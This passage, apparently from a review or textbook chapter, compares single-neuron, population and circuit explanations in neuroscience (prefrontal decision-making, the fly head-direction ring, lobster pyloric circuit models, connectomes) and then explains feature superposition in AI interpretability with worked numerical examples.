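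The motion signal reached the prefrontal cortex even when the monkey was supposed to judge colour. In one of the monkeys, strong motion that was irrelevant to the task moved the population's activity farther along the direction that encodes motion than moderate motion that was relevant. Yet the strong motion had almost no effect on the monkey's choice, while the moderate motion had a large one. This is a clear case of information that is present but not used, and someone with only the readout would have drawn the wrong conclusion about what was guiding the monkey.

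To find out how the brain could ignore a signal without blocking it, the researchers trained an artificial network on a similar task. It was recurrent, meaning that its neurons feed back to one another. They then took it apart. Without input, the network's activity can rest at any of a series of points that roughly form a line, called a line attractor, and its position on the line records the evidence so far. A brief input pushes the state off the line, and the state then slides back. Where it lands depends on a direction called the selection vector, s, which changes with context:

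movement along the line = s · input

The dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. As an invented example that behaves as the network does, suppose the coordinates are choice, motion and colour, and a pulse of motion is (1, 1, 0). When motion matters, s is (1, 1, −1), so the pulse moves the decision by 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. When colour matters, s is (1, −1, 1), so the pulse moves the decision by 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. In both contexts the pulse first pushes the state one step along the choice axis, and the network then doubles that step if motion matters or cancels it if colour matters.

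Neither the line nor the selection vector exists in any single neuron, which is perhaps the best argument in this section for explaining a computation by a population. The argument is less conclusive for the monkeys, because the mechanism comes from an artificial network whose activity resembles theirs. A circuit explanation would still require finding the connections in the brain that produce it. The colour data from one monkey were also ambiguous, and the researchers recorded most of the cells in separate sessions, so the "population" combines cells recorded on many different days. Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020), in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, later found that prefrontal activity passes from steady accumulation to rotation, which complicates the picture of one fixed line.

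A more general worry about manifolds is that the number of dimensions found in one task may reflect the task, so it shouldn't be taken as a property of the brain area. A monkey that spends its day making a few dozen similar reaches may show simple activity because the task is simple, even if its motor cortex is capable of much more complex activity. Rigotti and colleagues' measure could not exceed 24 dimensions because there were 24 conditions, and their cells reached that limit. This doesn't contradict the few dimensions found in motor cortex, because Churchland and colleagues looked for the patterns that account for most of the variation, while Rigotti and colleagues counted every dimension that a readout could use, however small.

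### The population doctrine

By 2015 Rafael Yuste was arguing that neuroscience should move from the neuron doctrine to networks and treat groups of cells as the functional units. In 2019 Shreya Saxena and John Cunningham described a "neural population doctrine", the view that populations are the essential unit of computation in many brain regions. In 2021 Becket Ebitz and Benjamin Hayden set out five ideas at its core: state spaces, manifolds, coding dimensions (directions that track a variable, like the motion direction above), subspaces (sets of such directions) and dynamics.

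The weaker version of the doctrine is that researchers learn more by analysing many cells together, which hardly anyone would deny. The stronger version is that a cell's response has no meaning outside its population. Vaccari and colleagues do not go that far. They accept ensembles as functional units but insist that individual neurons still do the computing. The XOR example supports them because the solution depends on one cell that multiplies its inputs. A population of any size would fail if every cell only added up its inputs.

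The right unit of explanation may even change within a single trial. In *Dual Coding Theory Explains Biphasic Collective Computation in Neural Decision-Making*, Daniels, Flack and Krakauer (2017) analysed 169 channels from the prefrontal cortex of a monkey that judged the direction of moving dots, then waited for a signal before answering with an eye movement. Before the signal, a decoder needed about 20 channels to predict the monkey's decision nearly as well as it could from all 169. Around the time of the eye movement, one or two were enough. Supporters of populations and of single neurons could therefore each find evidence in the same patch of cortex, about half a second apart. But both would be relying on a decoder, which shows only what a researcher can read from the recorded activity.

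### Interfering with populations

In 2014, Patrick Sadtler and colleagues tested whether a manifold constrains what an animal can learn. Monkeys moved a cursor through a brain-computer interface, which translated the activity of about 90 units in motor cortex into cursor movement. Because the researchers had written the translation, they knew exactly how the activity moved the cursor. They found that the activity lay close to a ten-dimensional manifold, and then changed the translation in one of two ways.

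In a simplified example with three cells, cells 1 and 2 always fire at equal rates, so the activity of the three cells lies on a plane. At first, the summed rates of cells 1 and 2 move the cursor sideways and cell 3 moves it up. One kind of change swaps these roles, and the monkey can cope by learning to produce its existing patterns at different times. The other kind makes sideways movement depend on the rate of cell 1 minus the rate of cell 2. That difference is zero for every existing pattern, so the monkey has to produce a pattern off the plane to move the cursor sideways.

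The monkeys generally regained control within a session after changes that kept to the manifold, but learned little when a change required them to leave it. Single-cell tuning would not obviously predict this difference, because both kinds of change require cells to fire differently from before. Emily Oby and colleagues reported in 2019 that monkeys could acquire new patterns with several days of training, so the limit is not absolute. The limit seems to reflect what the existing connections make easy, which is a fact about the brain rather than an artefact of the analysis.

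Two experiments in 2019 interfered more directly, using light to activate chosen cells in the visual cortex of mice. Unlike Dalgleish and colleagues, the researchers first observed what the cells responded to. Luis Carrillo-Reid, Yuste and colleagues trained mice to respond to one pattern of stripes and not to another, and identified an ensemble, a group of cells that were active together when the mice saw the first pattern. Activating just two well-chosen members could set off the whole ensemble. This improved the mice's performance and could trigger the correct response with nothing on the screen. Activating cells that were not selective for the patterns made performance worse.

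James Marshel, Karl Deisseroth and colleagues activated groups of mouse neurons that preferred the same orientation. When they activated enough of these neurons, many others with similar preferences also became active, and the mice responded as though they had seen stripes at that orientation.

These results are the strongest evidence for the population view so far, because the animals acted on the patterns that the researchers imposed. But they also make it hard to leave single cells out of the explanation. In both experiments, the researchers chose which cells to activate based on what each one responded to, and in one experiment, activating two cells was enough to affect behavior.

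## What does a circuit explain in a brain?

Stimulating two cells in a mouse's visual cortex can activate a whole ensemble only because connections carry activity from those two cells to the rest. To explain the ensemble by its circuit, researchers have to identify those connections and show how they produce the pattern of activity. Neuroscientists disagree about whether this would explain the mouse's behavior, or only how the pattern that explains the behavior arises.

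### Sherrington and Hopfield

In 2021 David Barack and John Krakauer named the two sides of this disagreement after Charles Sherrington, who explained reflexes by the nerve cells that produce them, and John Hopfield, who showed how a network could compute with patterns spread over all its units. On the Sherringtonian view, thinking consists of signals that pass from cell to cell, and each cell does something particular to the signals it receives. On the Hopfieldian view, it consists of movement through a space of representations, such as a population's state space, and can be explained without mentioning particular cells.

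Both sides accept that single cells and populations matter, but they disagree about the order of explanation. A Sherringtonian can even accept a population code, as long as each cell's connections explain its part in the code. Barack and Krakauer think that wiring explains why a population's activity takes a certain path, and that the path explains the behaviour. In the same way, a throw explains a ball's speed, and the speed explains why the ball breaks a window.

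Work on how monkeys judge the direction of moving dots shows the appeal of the Sherringtonian view. Cells in the brain's motion area each prefer one direction. They send signals to cells in the parietal cortex, which subtract the evidence for "left" from the evidence for "right" and add up the difference over time. When the total passes a threshold, the monkey looks to the chosen side. The account locates every step in the brain, so it predicts what should go wrong if someone damages a particular connection. But it may be too simple, because many of the parietal cells don't add up evidence individually, and the pattern appears only when researchers combine the cells' activity.

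The best argument for the Hopfieldian view is that particular cells seem to be replaceable. Different samples of cells give similar paths through state space, so a full list of cells and connections would include a great deal that the explanation doesn't need. Some properties also belong to the population rather than to any single cell. One is the dimensionality of the population's activity, which fell when Rigotti's monkeys made errors.

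Barack and Krakauer favour the Hopfieldian view for cognition, partly because the same movement can have different meanings. A person can wave to say hello or to call for help. If the brain worked by dedicated, reflex-like circuits, it would need a separate one for each meaning of each movement, and so an enormous number of circuits. This is a good objection to pathways in which each cell has one fixed meaning, but a weaker one to circuits whose cells respond differently in different contexts, as many prefrontal cells do. They also point out that any cell-by-cell system can be redescribed as movement through a space, while the reverse may not be true. However, we learn little about how a particular system works from a description that fits every system.

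In *Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views on neural computations*, Lin, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) suggest that the spinal cord may suit one view and the more flexible parts of the cortex the other. They set up a conference debate on whether the two views can be reconciled, with Barack and Krakauer among the speakers. Researchers can already give both explanations at once for one small part of the fly's brain.

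### The fly's compass

The ellipsoid body is a ring-shaped structure near the centre of the fly's brain. E-PG neurons, also called compass neurons, have their dendrites arranged around the ring, and neighbouring cells prefer neighbouring headings, as *Estimating orientation in natural scenes* describes. At any moment there is a single bump of activity on the ring. According to *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables with a handful of neurons*, the bump moves around the ring as the fly turns, stays in place when the fly stops, and continues to track turns in darkness.

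In Hopfieldian terms, each heading is a point in the compass cells' activation space, and a full turn of the fly traces out a ring-shaped manifold. Barack and Krakauer require that a true representation be able to occur without its usual cause. The bump seems to qualify, since it persists when no landmark is in view.

Theorists had worked out decades earlier how cells could produce such a bump. *Ring Attractor Dynamics Emerge from a Spiking Model of the Entire Protocerebral Bridge* describes a ring attractor as a network in which neighbouring units connect to form a ring, and the bump's position on the ring encodes an angle. Typically, nearby units excite one another and inhibition suppresses the rest, so one bump can sustain itself anywhere on the ring, but two can't coexist for long.

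The bump also has to move when the fly turns. *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* traces this movement to a loop between the compass neurons and a second population, the P-EN neurons, which carry signals about how fast the fly is turning. P-EN neurons receive the bump and send it back to the ring shifted by one step, with one set shifting it clockwise and another counterclockwise. The two sets are equally active and cancel out when the fly is still, but during a turn one set is more active and moves the bump in its direction.

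Here is one step of the process with invented numbers. The bump is centred on position 4, and a turn has doubled the strength of the clockwise copy.

| Position on the ring | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bump | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Clockwise copy, doubled | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Counterclockwise copy | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

The total is centred at 4.25, a quarter of a step clockwise. Inhibition then trims the bump back to its usual width, and the next step begins from the new position. If the copies were equal, the total would be 1, 3, 4, 3, 1, still centred on 4. The bump therefore moves only while the fly turns, and its overall movement reflects how far the fly has turned so far.

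The fly also uses the bump. *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila* reports that briefly stimulating one type of P-EN neuron made the bump jump. The researchers analysed trials in which the bump had been steady before the jump, which suggests that the fly was trying to walk straight. Soon after the jump the fly typically turned, as though correcting its course. If the bump had jumped clockwise, the fly usually turned right, which moves the bump counterclockwise. In 40 percent of trials the turn brought the bump back to where it had started. The stimulation might have triggered turning by some other route, but that would not easily explain why the direction of the turn depended on the direction of the jump.

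Researchers could not learn all of this from the wiring alone. For the model in *Reverse Engineering and Robotics as Tools for Analyzing Neural Circuits*, they took the circuit's structure from anatomy but had no measured strengths for its synapses. They used a computer to search for strengths that would make the circuit work as a ring attractor, so they needed to know what the population did before they could complete the circuit. Further downstream, the fly can rotate a direction by 180 degrees, and *Neuronal calcium spikes enable vector inversion in the Drosophila brain* attributes this to a kind of electrical event inside the cells, which a diagram of connections would not show.

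Mammals also have head direction cells, and their activity also seems to follow a ring. But the cells are scattered across several brain regions, and nobody has yet been able to measure the wiring between them. A Hopfieldian can say that the ring is what matters because both animals share it. For a Sherringtonian, the mammal's ring is still unexplained because the wiring is unknown.

### Twenty million stomach rhythms

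The fly's circuit raises the question of whether the right wiring diagram would explain any behaviour. The stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about 30 neurons that controls stomach muscles in crabs and lobsters, should be an easy test. One of its outputs is the pyloric rhythm, in which three types of cell, PD, LP and PY, fire bursts in that order. Researchers have long known which of these cells connect to which. PD belongs to a pacemaker group that bursts by itself and inhibits the other two types. When the inhibition ends, they rebound and fire, LP before PY.

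Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) asked how precisely a lobster would have to set the strengths of these connections and the properties of the cells. They built a simplified model with one cell for the pacemaker group, one for LP and one for PY, joined by seven inhibitory synapses. They used five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, which differed in their electrical properties. Each of the four synapses onto the pacemaker or LP could have any of five strengths, and each of the three onto PY any of six. The lowest strength was zero, meaning no synapse. They simulated every combination:

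5 × 5 × 6 × 5⁴ × 6³ = 20,250,000 circuits

About 20 percent of the model circuits produced bursts in the right order. For a stricter test, the researchers measured 15 features of the rhythm in recordings from 99 lobsters, such as the length of each burst, and required a model to fall within the lobsters' range on all of them. That left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2 percent of the total.

The successful circuits had little in common. All 150 combinations of cells could produce the rhythm with some set of synapses. Six of the seven synapses appeared at every strength tested, including zero. The seventh, from LP to PY, was nearly always weak or absent, as it is in real animals. Even among circuits whose 15 features all matched to within 10 percent, most synapses varied over the full range. Circuits with identical synapses but different cells could also behave very differently. In one such circuit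 the pacemaker fell silent, in another the bursts came in the wrong order, and a third produced the correct rhythm.

These results count against the claim that the wiring is the explanation, if "wiring" means a map of which cells connect to which. All 20 million circuits were versions of the same map, and nearly 98 percent of them failed the strict test. Adding the precise strength of every connection would complete the description of one lobster's circuit, but most of those strengths could be very different in the next lobster.

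However, a looser circuit explanation, based on identified cells and their connections, still holds across circuits whose details differ. A pacemaker inhibits two followers, which rebound at different times, and the synapse from LP to PY has to stay weak. The pacemaker also largely sets the tempo, since fast and slow rhythms came from different versions of the pacemaker cell.

Averaging measurements across animals can produce a circuit model that fails, even when the circuit works in each animal. Suppose a rhythm requires the strengths of two synapses to multiply to 16. One animal has strengths of 2 and 8, and another has 8 and 2. A model built from their averages would have strengths of 5 and 5, whose product is 25, so it would not produce the rhythm.

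The results so far come from models, and a model that works with odd settings doesn't prove that any animal has those settings. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues used their own experiments and models to question Prinz and colleagues' conclusion. But real animals do vary. In a lecture abstract in *27th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting (CNS*2018)*, Eve Marder reports two- to sixfold differences in many of the properties that shape activity in the ganglion. Crabs' rhythms cope well with large changes in temperature or acidity but break down under extreme conditions, which exposes the differences between animals. *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability in the Balance of Intrinsic and Synaptic Conductances* notes that circuits break down in different ways. The detailed settings therefore help explain what will happen to a particular crab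 if the water gets too hot, even though they aren't needed to explain the rhythm crabs share.

It is also unclear how much a circuit's behavior depends on its connections rather than on the properties of its cells. Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025), in *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, made 100 different models of the pyloric circuit and randomly altered either the cells' electrical properties or the synapses. In every model, changes to the cells disrupted the rhythm more easily than changes to the synapses. Each test of the cells altered 27 parameters and each test of the synapses altered seven, which may account for some of the difference. In the leech, the synapses seem to matter more. *Synaptic Strengths Dominate Phasing of Motor Circuit* reports that a model with one set of cell properties could reproduce the individual firing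 patterns of six leeches when its synapses had close to the strengths measured in each animal.

Silencing one part of a circuit doesn't always reveal its influence on the other parts. *Neurobiological reduction* (Parker, 2022) gives an example in which one cell inhibits two output cells, and the second output cell inhibits the first. Silencing the cell that inhibits both lets the first output cell fire more, but it also lets the second fire more, which increases the second's inhibition of the first. The first output cell's activity may not change, and an experimenter who recorded only from that cell would wrongly conclude that the silenced cell had no influence on it.

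### Complete wiring diagrams

A connectome is a map of all the connections in a nervous system or part of one. Researchers make one by slicing the tissue very thinly, photographing the slices with an electron microscope and tracing each cell through the stack.

The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and researchers have had most of its wiring diagram since the 1980s. The connections are much the same from worm to worm. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, from 2011, says that a wiring diagram is probably necessary for understanding a nervous system but may not be sufficient. In 2023 Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and their colleagues activated worm neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded. The signals did not spread as the researchers had expected from the anatomy, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they have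 no synapse with.

Neuromodulators can change what a circuit does without changing its wiring. The lobster's pyloric circuit, for example, produces many different rhythms under different modulators. Diao, Elliott and colleagues (2017), in *Neuromodulatory connectivity defines the structure of a behavioral neural network*, give this as one reason why diagrams of synapses often reveal little about function. They mapped the chemical signals that control how a fly pupa sheds its outer skin, signals that a connectome of synapses alone would leave out, and found that the cells receiving them form ordered layers.

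In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the connectome of an adult fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and some 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and his colleagues used it to build a simulation in which every neuron had the same simple electrical properties and the number of synapses set the strength of each connection. When they activated the simulated taste neurons, the model correctly predicted many of the neurons that respond to sugar and are needed to start feeding. Its success is surprising, given how much the properties of cells matter in the lobster. Perhaps they matter less when signals mainly travel in one direction, from taste neurons to the mouth, than when cells have to keep up a rhythm together.

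Connectomes have also led researchers to effects that nobody had looked for. *Connectomes*, a 2026 review, describes one in the fly's nerve cord, which is roughly equivalent to our spinal cord. A map of the cord showed eight neurons with synapses onto the giant fibres, a pair of cells that trigger the fly's escape. Researchers predicted that these neurons would affect the escape circuit, and when they activated the neurons with light, the giant fibres became easier to excite. Maps are now large enough to follow such pathways between brain and body, which Bates, Phelps and colleagues (2025) set out to do in *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*.

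The most ambitious map of mammalian brain tissue so far is from the MICrONS consortium, which in 2025 published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex containing about 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses. Before slicing the tissue, the researchers had recorded the activity of about 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched videos, so they could compare cells' responses with their connections. Zhuokun Ding and colleagues found that cells with similar responses were more likely to connect, even after allowing for how close together their branches ran. This may explain how activity spread between cells with similar preferences in Marshel and Deisseroth's experiments. But it is a statistical tendency in one piece of one mouse's brain, and it explains little about how the mouse recognises what it sees.

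Critics of connectomics doubt that larger maps will close this gap. *Promisomics and the Short-Circuiting of Mind* argues that one circuit can serve several functions and several circuits can serve one, so nobody can simply read function from structure. *Circuit analysis of the Drosophila brain using connectivity-based neuronal classification reveals organization of key communication pathways*, itself a connectomics study, calls a complete diagram a prerequisite but says that more data alone won't yield the mechanism. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a microprocessor and failed to explain how it works, even though its wiring is completely known. Researchers knew what to look for in the wiring of the fly's compass because they had a theory of the ring and recordings of the bump, but they have neither for most of a connectome.

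### Circuits inferred from activity

For most tasks that interest psychologists, researchers have recordings of activity but no wiring diagram, so some try to infer a circuit from the activity.

Low-rank networks show why this might be possible. Suppose that every weight in a recurrent network is the product of two numbers, one for the receiving neuron and one for the sending neuron:

weight from neuron j to neuron i = mᵢ nⱼ

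If y is a neuron's activity, the total input to neuron i is then

mᵢ × (n₁y₁ + n₂y₂ + …)

The sum in brackets is the same for every neuron. With three neurons, let n be (1, 1, 0), m be (2, 0, 1) and the activities be 3, 1 and 5. The sum is 4, and the inputs are 8, 0 and 4. Different activities can change the sum, but the inputs stay in the proportion 2 : 0 : 1. The wiring reduces the population's activity to one number and uses it to push the population along one direction. Such a set of weights is "rank one". With a few more pairs of m and n, the wiring reduces the activity to a few numbers and pushes the population along a few directions, however many neurons the network has.

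Weights like these force activity onto a low-dimensional manifold. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions*, published in 2026, reports that activity in networks trained on simple tasks settles into two or three dimensions, apparently because the tasks are simple. In *Engineering recurrent neural networks from task-relevant manifolds and dynamics*, Pollock and Jazayeri (2020) chose a ring-shaped manifold and calculated connections that would produce it. This shows that a circuit can produce such a manifold, but not that a brain uses that circuit.

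Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, developed a method for finding a small circuit in the activity of a large network. The method assumes that the activity of many neurons, y, is a mixture of the activity of a few nodes, x, which influence one another:

y = Qx

rate of change of x = −x + ReLU(w x + v u)

Here u is the input from the task, v carries it to the nodes, and w is the small circuit's wiring. Each column of Q is the pattern of activity that one node produces across all the neurons. A computer adjusts v, w, Q and a readout until the small circuit reproduces the recorded activity and the choices.

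They tried it on Mante and Sussillo's task of judging either the motion or the colour of moving dots, depending on the context. They trained an artificial network of 50 neurons to do the task, and most of its neurons developed mixed selectivity. They then fitted a circuit of eight nodes, two each for context, motion, colour and choice. The circuit accounted for 96 percent of the variance in the network's activity, and its wiring was easy to understand. Evidence for "left" or "right" excited the matching choice node, and each context node inhibited the nodes for the irrelevant feature.

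A good fit doesn't show that the network works this way, so they compared the small circuit with the network's real weights, which the fitting method had never received. They used Q to translate the 50-by-50 table of weights into an 8-by-8 table, which had a correlation of 0.89 with the inferred wiring. Each connection in the small circuit corresponds to a slight, patterned change in the large network's weights, so they could also test the circuit by altering the network. When they weakened the pattern for the motion context's inhibition of colour, colour began to influence the network's choices on motion trials, as the small circuit had predicted.

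The nodes are patterns over the whole population, as in the Hopfieldian view, but they also have the specific connections that a Sherringtonian would want, and removing these has specific effects. In 200 networks trained on the same task, the small circuits fell into three groups with different balances of excitation and inhibition, but in all three the context inhibited the irrelevant evidence. As with the lobster's rhythm, a looser description of the circuit held across networks even though the details differed.

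This seems to conflict with Mante and Sussillo's finding that irrelevant motion reaches the prefrontal cortex unblocked. To test the two accounts, Langdon and Engel trained a linear decoder to read the motion from their artificial network's activity. The irrelevant motion signal was as strong as the relevant one along the decoder's direction. But pushing the activity along that direction barely changed the network's choices, while an equal push along the small circuit's motion direction clearly changed them. The decoder had therefore picked up information that the network hardly used. Their networks also had the selection vector that Mante and Sussillo described, which Langdon and Engel regard as a local description of the same inhibition.

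They then fitted the method to Mante and Sussillo's recordings from the two monkeys. Again the irrelevant evidence was suppressed, and the suppression was weaker on trials where the monkeys made mistakes, as expected if the monkeys rely on that suppression. But the fitted activity accounted for only 11 percent of the variance in one monkey's cells and 7 percent in the other's. The researchers had also decided in advance what the eight nodes would stand for, so the method could not have discovered a node for something they had not thought of. When they removed the connections between nodes, the method found directions in the same recordings along which the irrelevant evidence was much less suppressed. To find out which directions the monkeys use, someone would have to stimulate the cortex along each one and see whether the monkeys' choices change.

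## Why do many AI researchers prefer features to neurons?

Langdon and Engel built their small circuits from patterns of activity across a whole network, because most of its neurons had mixed selectivity. Many researchers who study AI models similarly explain a model in terms of features, each with its own direction in activation space, because they regard most individual neurons as mixtures of several features.

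Olah and colleagues stated this position in 2020 as three claims, which they called speculative:

1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, and they correspond to directions.
2. Weights connect features to form circuits.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks.

They modelled the list on three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. His third claim, about how cells form, was badly wrong, but they thought strong claims were worth stating even at the risk of such an error.

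The first claim still leaves room for neurons, because a neuron is a direction. Olah and colleagues often found it most helpful to talk about single neurons, and much of their evidence concerns them. They offered seven kinds of evidence that certain neurons detect curves. They generated images that excite a neuron as much as possible, and these contained curves. They checked which photographs excite it most, tested it on curves they had drawn, and rotated the photographs to see the next neuron in the family start responding as the first stopped. They also read a curve-detecting procedure off the incoming weights and found that later neurons use the output to detect shapes such as circles and spirals. Finally, they set all the weights by hand based on their understanding, and the result behaved much like the original.

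This is more thorough than most studies of single cells in brains, and it covers both what activates the neuron and how the network uses it. It is evidence that some neurons are good units of explanation, but the argument for using directions instead is based on the neurons that aren't.

### The argument for superposition

The argument has four steps:

1. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things.
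2. A network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons.
3. Any one input contains only a few of these concepts.
4. If concepts are rarely present together, a network makes smaller errors by giving them overlapping directions than by giving some of them a neuron each and dropping the rest.

Training favours small errors, so networks probably do represent concepts in this way, and polysemantic neurons are the result.

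Researchers have observed the first step directly. InceptionV1 has a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and in 2023 GPT-4 could write a reasonably accurate short explanation for fewer than 2 percent of GPT-2's neurons. The second step is harder to establish because nobody can count a network's concepts without first knowing what they are, so Elhage and colleagues argue from examples. Language models store information about people with only a modest public presence, including several of the researchers themselves, who presumably come up less than once in a million words. A model could hardly have a separate neuron for every such person. The same example supports the third step, although that step would not hold for concepts as common as edges, which appear in most photographs.

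The fourth step is mathematical, and researchers can check it in networks small enough to understand completely. The conclusion is an inference about real networks. The best early evidence for it was a car detector in InceptionV1, whose signal the next layer mixes into dog neurons. The network had evidently separated cars from dogs before mixing them, so the mixing can't be a failure to tell them apart. Olah and colleagues suggest that the mixing frees neurons for other uses and does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same photograph.

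### A network with known features

In a real network, nobody has a list of the true features against which to check a theory. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained small networks on artificial data whose features they had chosen themselves. Each input is a list x of n numbers, and each number is the strength of one feature. It is zero with a fixed probability, called the sparsity, and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the list into m numbers, fewer than n, and then rebuild it:

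h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of the table of weights W is the direction the network gives to one feature. Wᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped, so the network reads a feature by measuring how far h extends along that feature's direction. WᵀW therefore lists how much each direction overlaps with itself and with every other. If all directions have a length of 1, the overlap is 1 for a direction with itself, 0 for two perpendicular directions and −1 for two opposite ones. Training adjusts W and the biases b to reduce the squared error of each feature, multiplied by its importance.

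Without the ReLU, the network does best by keeping the m most important features and ignoring the others. With the ReLU, it still does this when most features are present most of the time. But as Elhage and colleagues made the features sparser, their networks began to store extra ones in overlapping directions. The most important features kept their own dimensions longest.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, works through the smallest case, which has two features and one dimension. Each feature is present (1) with probability p and otherwise absent (0). One feature is assigned the direction +1 and the other −1, so the stored value h is the first minus the second. A positive h means the first feature is present, and a negative h means the second is. If both are present, they cancel, h is 0, and the network outputs 0 for both. Both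 outputs are then wrong, so the expected squared error is 2p². Storing only the first feature, and always outputting 0 for the second, gives an expected error of p. Sharing the dimension is therefore better whenever p is below one half. If each feature is present 5 percent of the time, the expected error is 0.005 with sharing and 0.05 without.

The ReLU is essential here because a linear readout of h can account for at most half of the variance in either feature, however rare the features are. A researcher who looked for these features with only a linear probe might conclude that the network barely represents them.

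### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store five equally important features in two dimensions, with each feature present 5 percent of the time. The features' directions formed a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and overlap by cos 72° = 0.309. Non-neighbouring directions are 144 degrees apart and overlap by −0.809. The table shows how the network processes two inputs when each feature has a direction of length 1 and a bias of −0.31.

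| Feature | Direction | Only 1 present, before bias | Output | 1 and 3 present, before bias | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1 | 0.69 | 0.191 | 0 |
| 2 | 72° | 0.309 | 0 | 0.618 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 144° | −0.809 | 0 | 0.191 | 0 |
| 4 | 216° | −0.809 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 288° | 0.309 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

When only feature 1 is present, its two neighbours each pick up a false signal of 0.309, called interference. The bias is just large enough to cancel it, and the ReLU removes the negative values, so only feature 1 is left. The bias also reduces feature 1's strength from 1 to 0.69, but longer directions can correct this. With a length of about 1.2 and a bias of about −0.45, a lone feature comes back at full strength. The trained networks made this kind of adjustment.

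When features 1 and 3 are both present, each moves h away from the other's direction, so both signals fall below the bias and the network outputs zero for both. Feature 2 lies between them and receives 0.309 from each, so the network outputs a positive value for it even though it is absent. The network handles neighbouring features better, because each adds to the other's signal. If all five features are present at equal strength, their directions sum to zero, so no decoder could distinguish that input from one with no features.

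How much this matters depends on how often features coincide. If each of the five is present in 5 percent of inputs, independently of the others, about 77 percent of inputs contain no features, 20 percent contain exactly one, and 2 percent contain two or more. If each is present in half of inputs, 81 percent contain two or more. The pentagon would then fail often, and networks trained on such dense features store two of the five and drop the other three.

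Elhage and colleagues also varied which features tend to occur together. Their networks tended to represent features that often occurred together in perpendicular directions, while features that never did interfered with each other. This may explain why a polysemantic neuron often responds to things that look unrelated. Cat faces and the fronts of cars can share a neuron with little interference because few photographs show both.

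So far this result concerns only directions, because the pentagon has no privileged basis and would work equally well at any angle. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues also applied a ReLU to the hidden layer, and features began to line up with its axes. When features were common, each neuron represented one feature. As features became sparser, some neurons represented several, and some networks contained both kinds of neuron.

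They also showed that shared neurons can compute as well as store. They trained a network with 40 neurons to output the absolute value of each of 100 features. The obvious method uses two neurons per feature, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so 40 neurons would handle only 20 features. When the features were sparse enough, the network shared its neurons among more than 20 features, with some loss of accuracy. Many neurons had a large weight from one feature and smaller weights from others. Such a neuron would look monosemantic to anyone who examined only the inputs that excite it most.

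Experiments like these show the solution that training found, which may not be the best one. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proves that overlapping directions are better for very sparse features in a close relative of this network. That network has no bias and replaces the ReLU with an odd power such as the cube, which shrinks small overlaps while leaving 1 unchanged (0.309³ is about 0.03). The paper measures how far the error falls below that of a network that always outputs zero. This reduction is proportional to pd with perpendicular directions, where d is the number of hidden dimensions and p is the probability that a feature is present. It is proportional to pd³ with overlapping directions and the cube, provided there are enough features and p is small enough. For ten dimensions, that is a hundredfold advantage,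 ignoring constants. The proof does not establish how sparse the features of real models are.

### Near-perpendicular directions

A large layer has room for far more distinct directions than a two-dimensional space. A space of m dimensions holds only m perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with m, for any fixed definition of "nearly". Two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√m, which is about 0.7 in two dimensions and 0.01 in 10,000.

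If k features are present at strength 1 in a layer of m dimensions, their small overlaps add positive or negative interference to every other feature, and the total on each is typically about √(k/m). In a layer of 10,000 dimensions, 100 active features produce interference of about 0.1, which a small negative bias can largely remove. With 10,000 active features, the interference is about 1, as strong as the signal. Interference depends much more on how many features are present at once than on how many the layer stores, so a layer can store more features when fewer are present at once.

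Mathematicians study the same problem under the name of compressed sensing, which is the recovery of a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, from a much smaller number of measurements. The main result is that, for suitable measurements,

m ≈ constant × k log(d/k)

are enough to recover k nonzero numbers in a list of d. For 100 active features out of a million, k log(d/k) is about 920. The catch is that the decoder has to search for the sparsest list that fits the measurements. Shi and colleagues point out that a single linear readout, if it has to work for every combination of active features, needs a width that grows nearly with the square of k.

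A network's next layer takes weighted sums and applies a simple nonlinear function rather than carrying out that search. A researcher with a powerful decoder might therefore recover features that the network can't easily use.

A network also needs more neurons to compute new features than to store existing ones. Micah Adler and Nir Shavit analysed networks that combine sparse yes-or-no features, for instance by reporting whether two particular features are both present. A layer of width m can store a number of such results that grows exponentially with m. But if a network with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision must be able to compute any chosen set of results, the size of that set can grow only about as fast as m²/log m. The exponential figures in arguments for superposition therefore describe storage and overstate how many new features a network can compute.

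### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Superposition would produce polysemantic neurons, but so would at least three other things. Shi and colleagues adopt a definition of superposition with two requirements: the features' directions overlap, and a single decoder can still recover each feature to within a stated error. Finding a polysemantic neuron does not show that either requirement is met.

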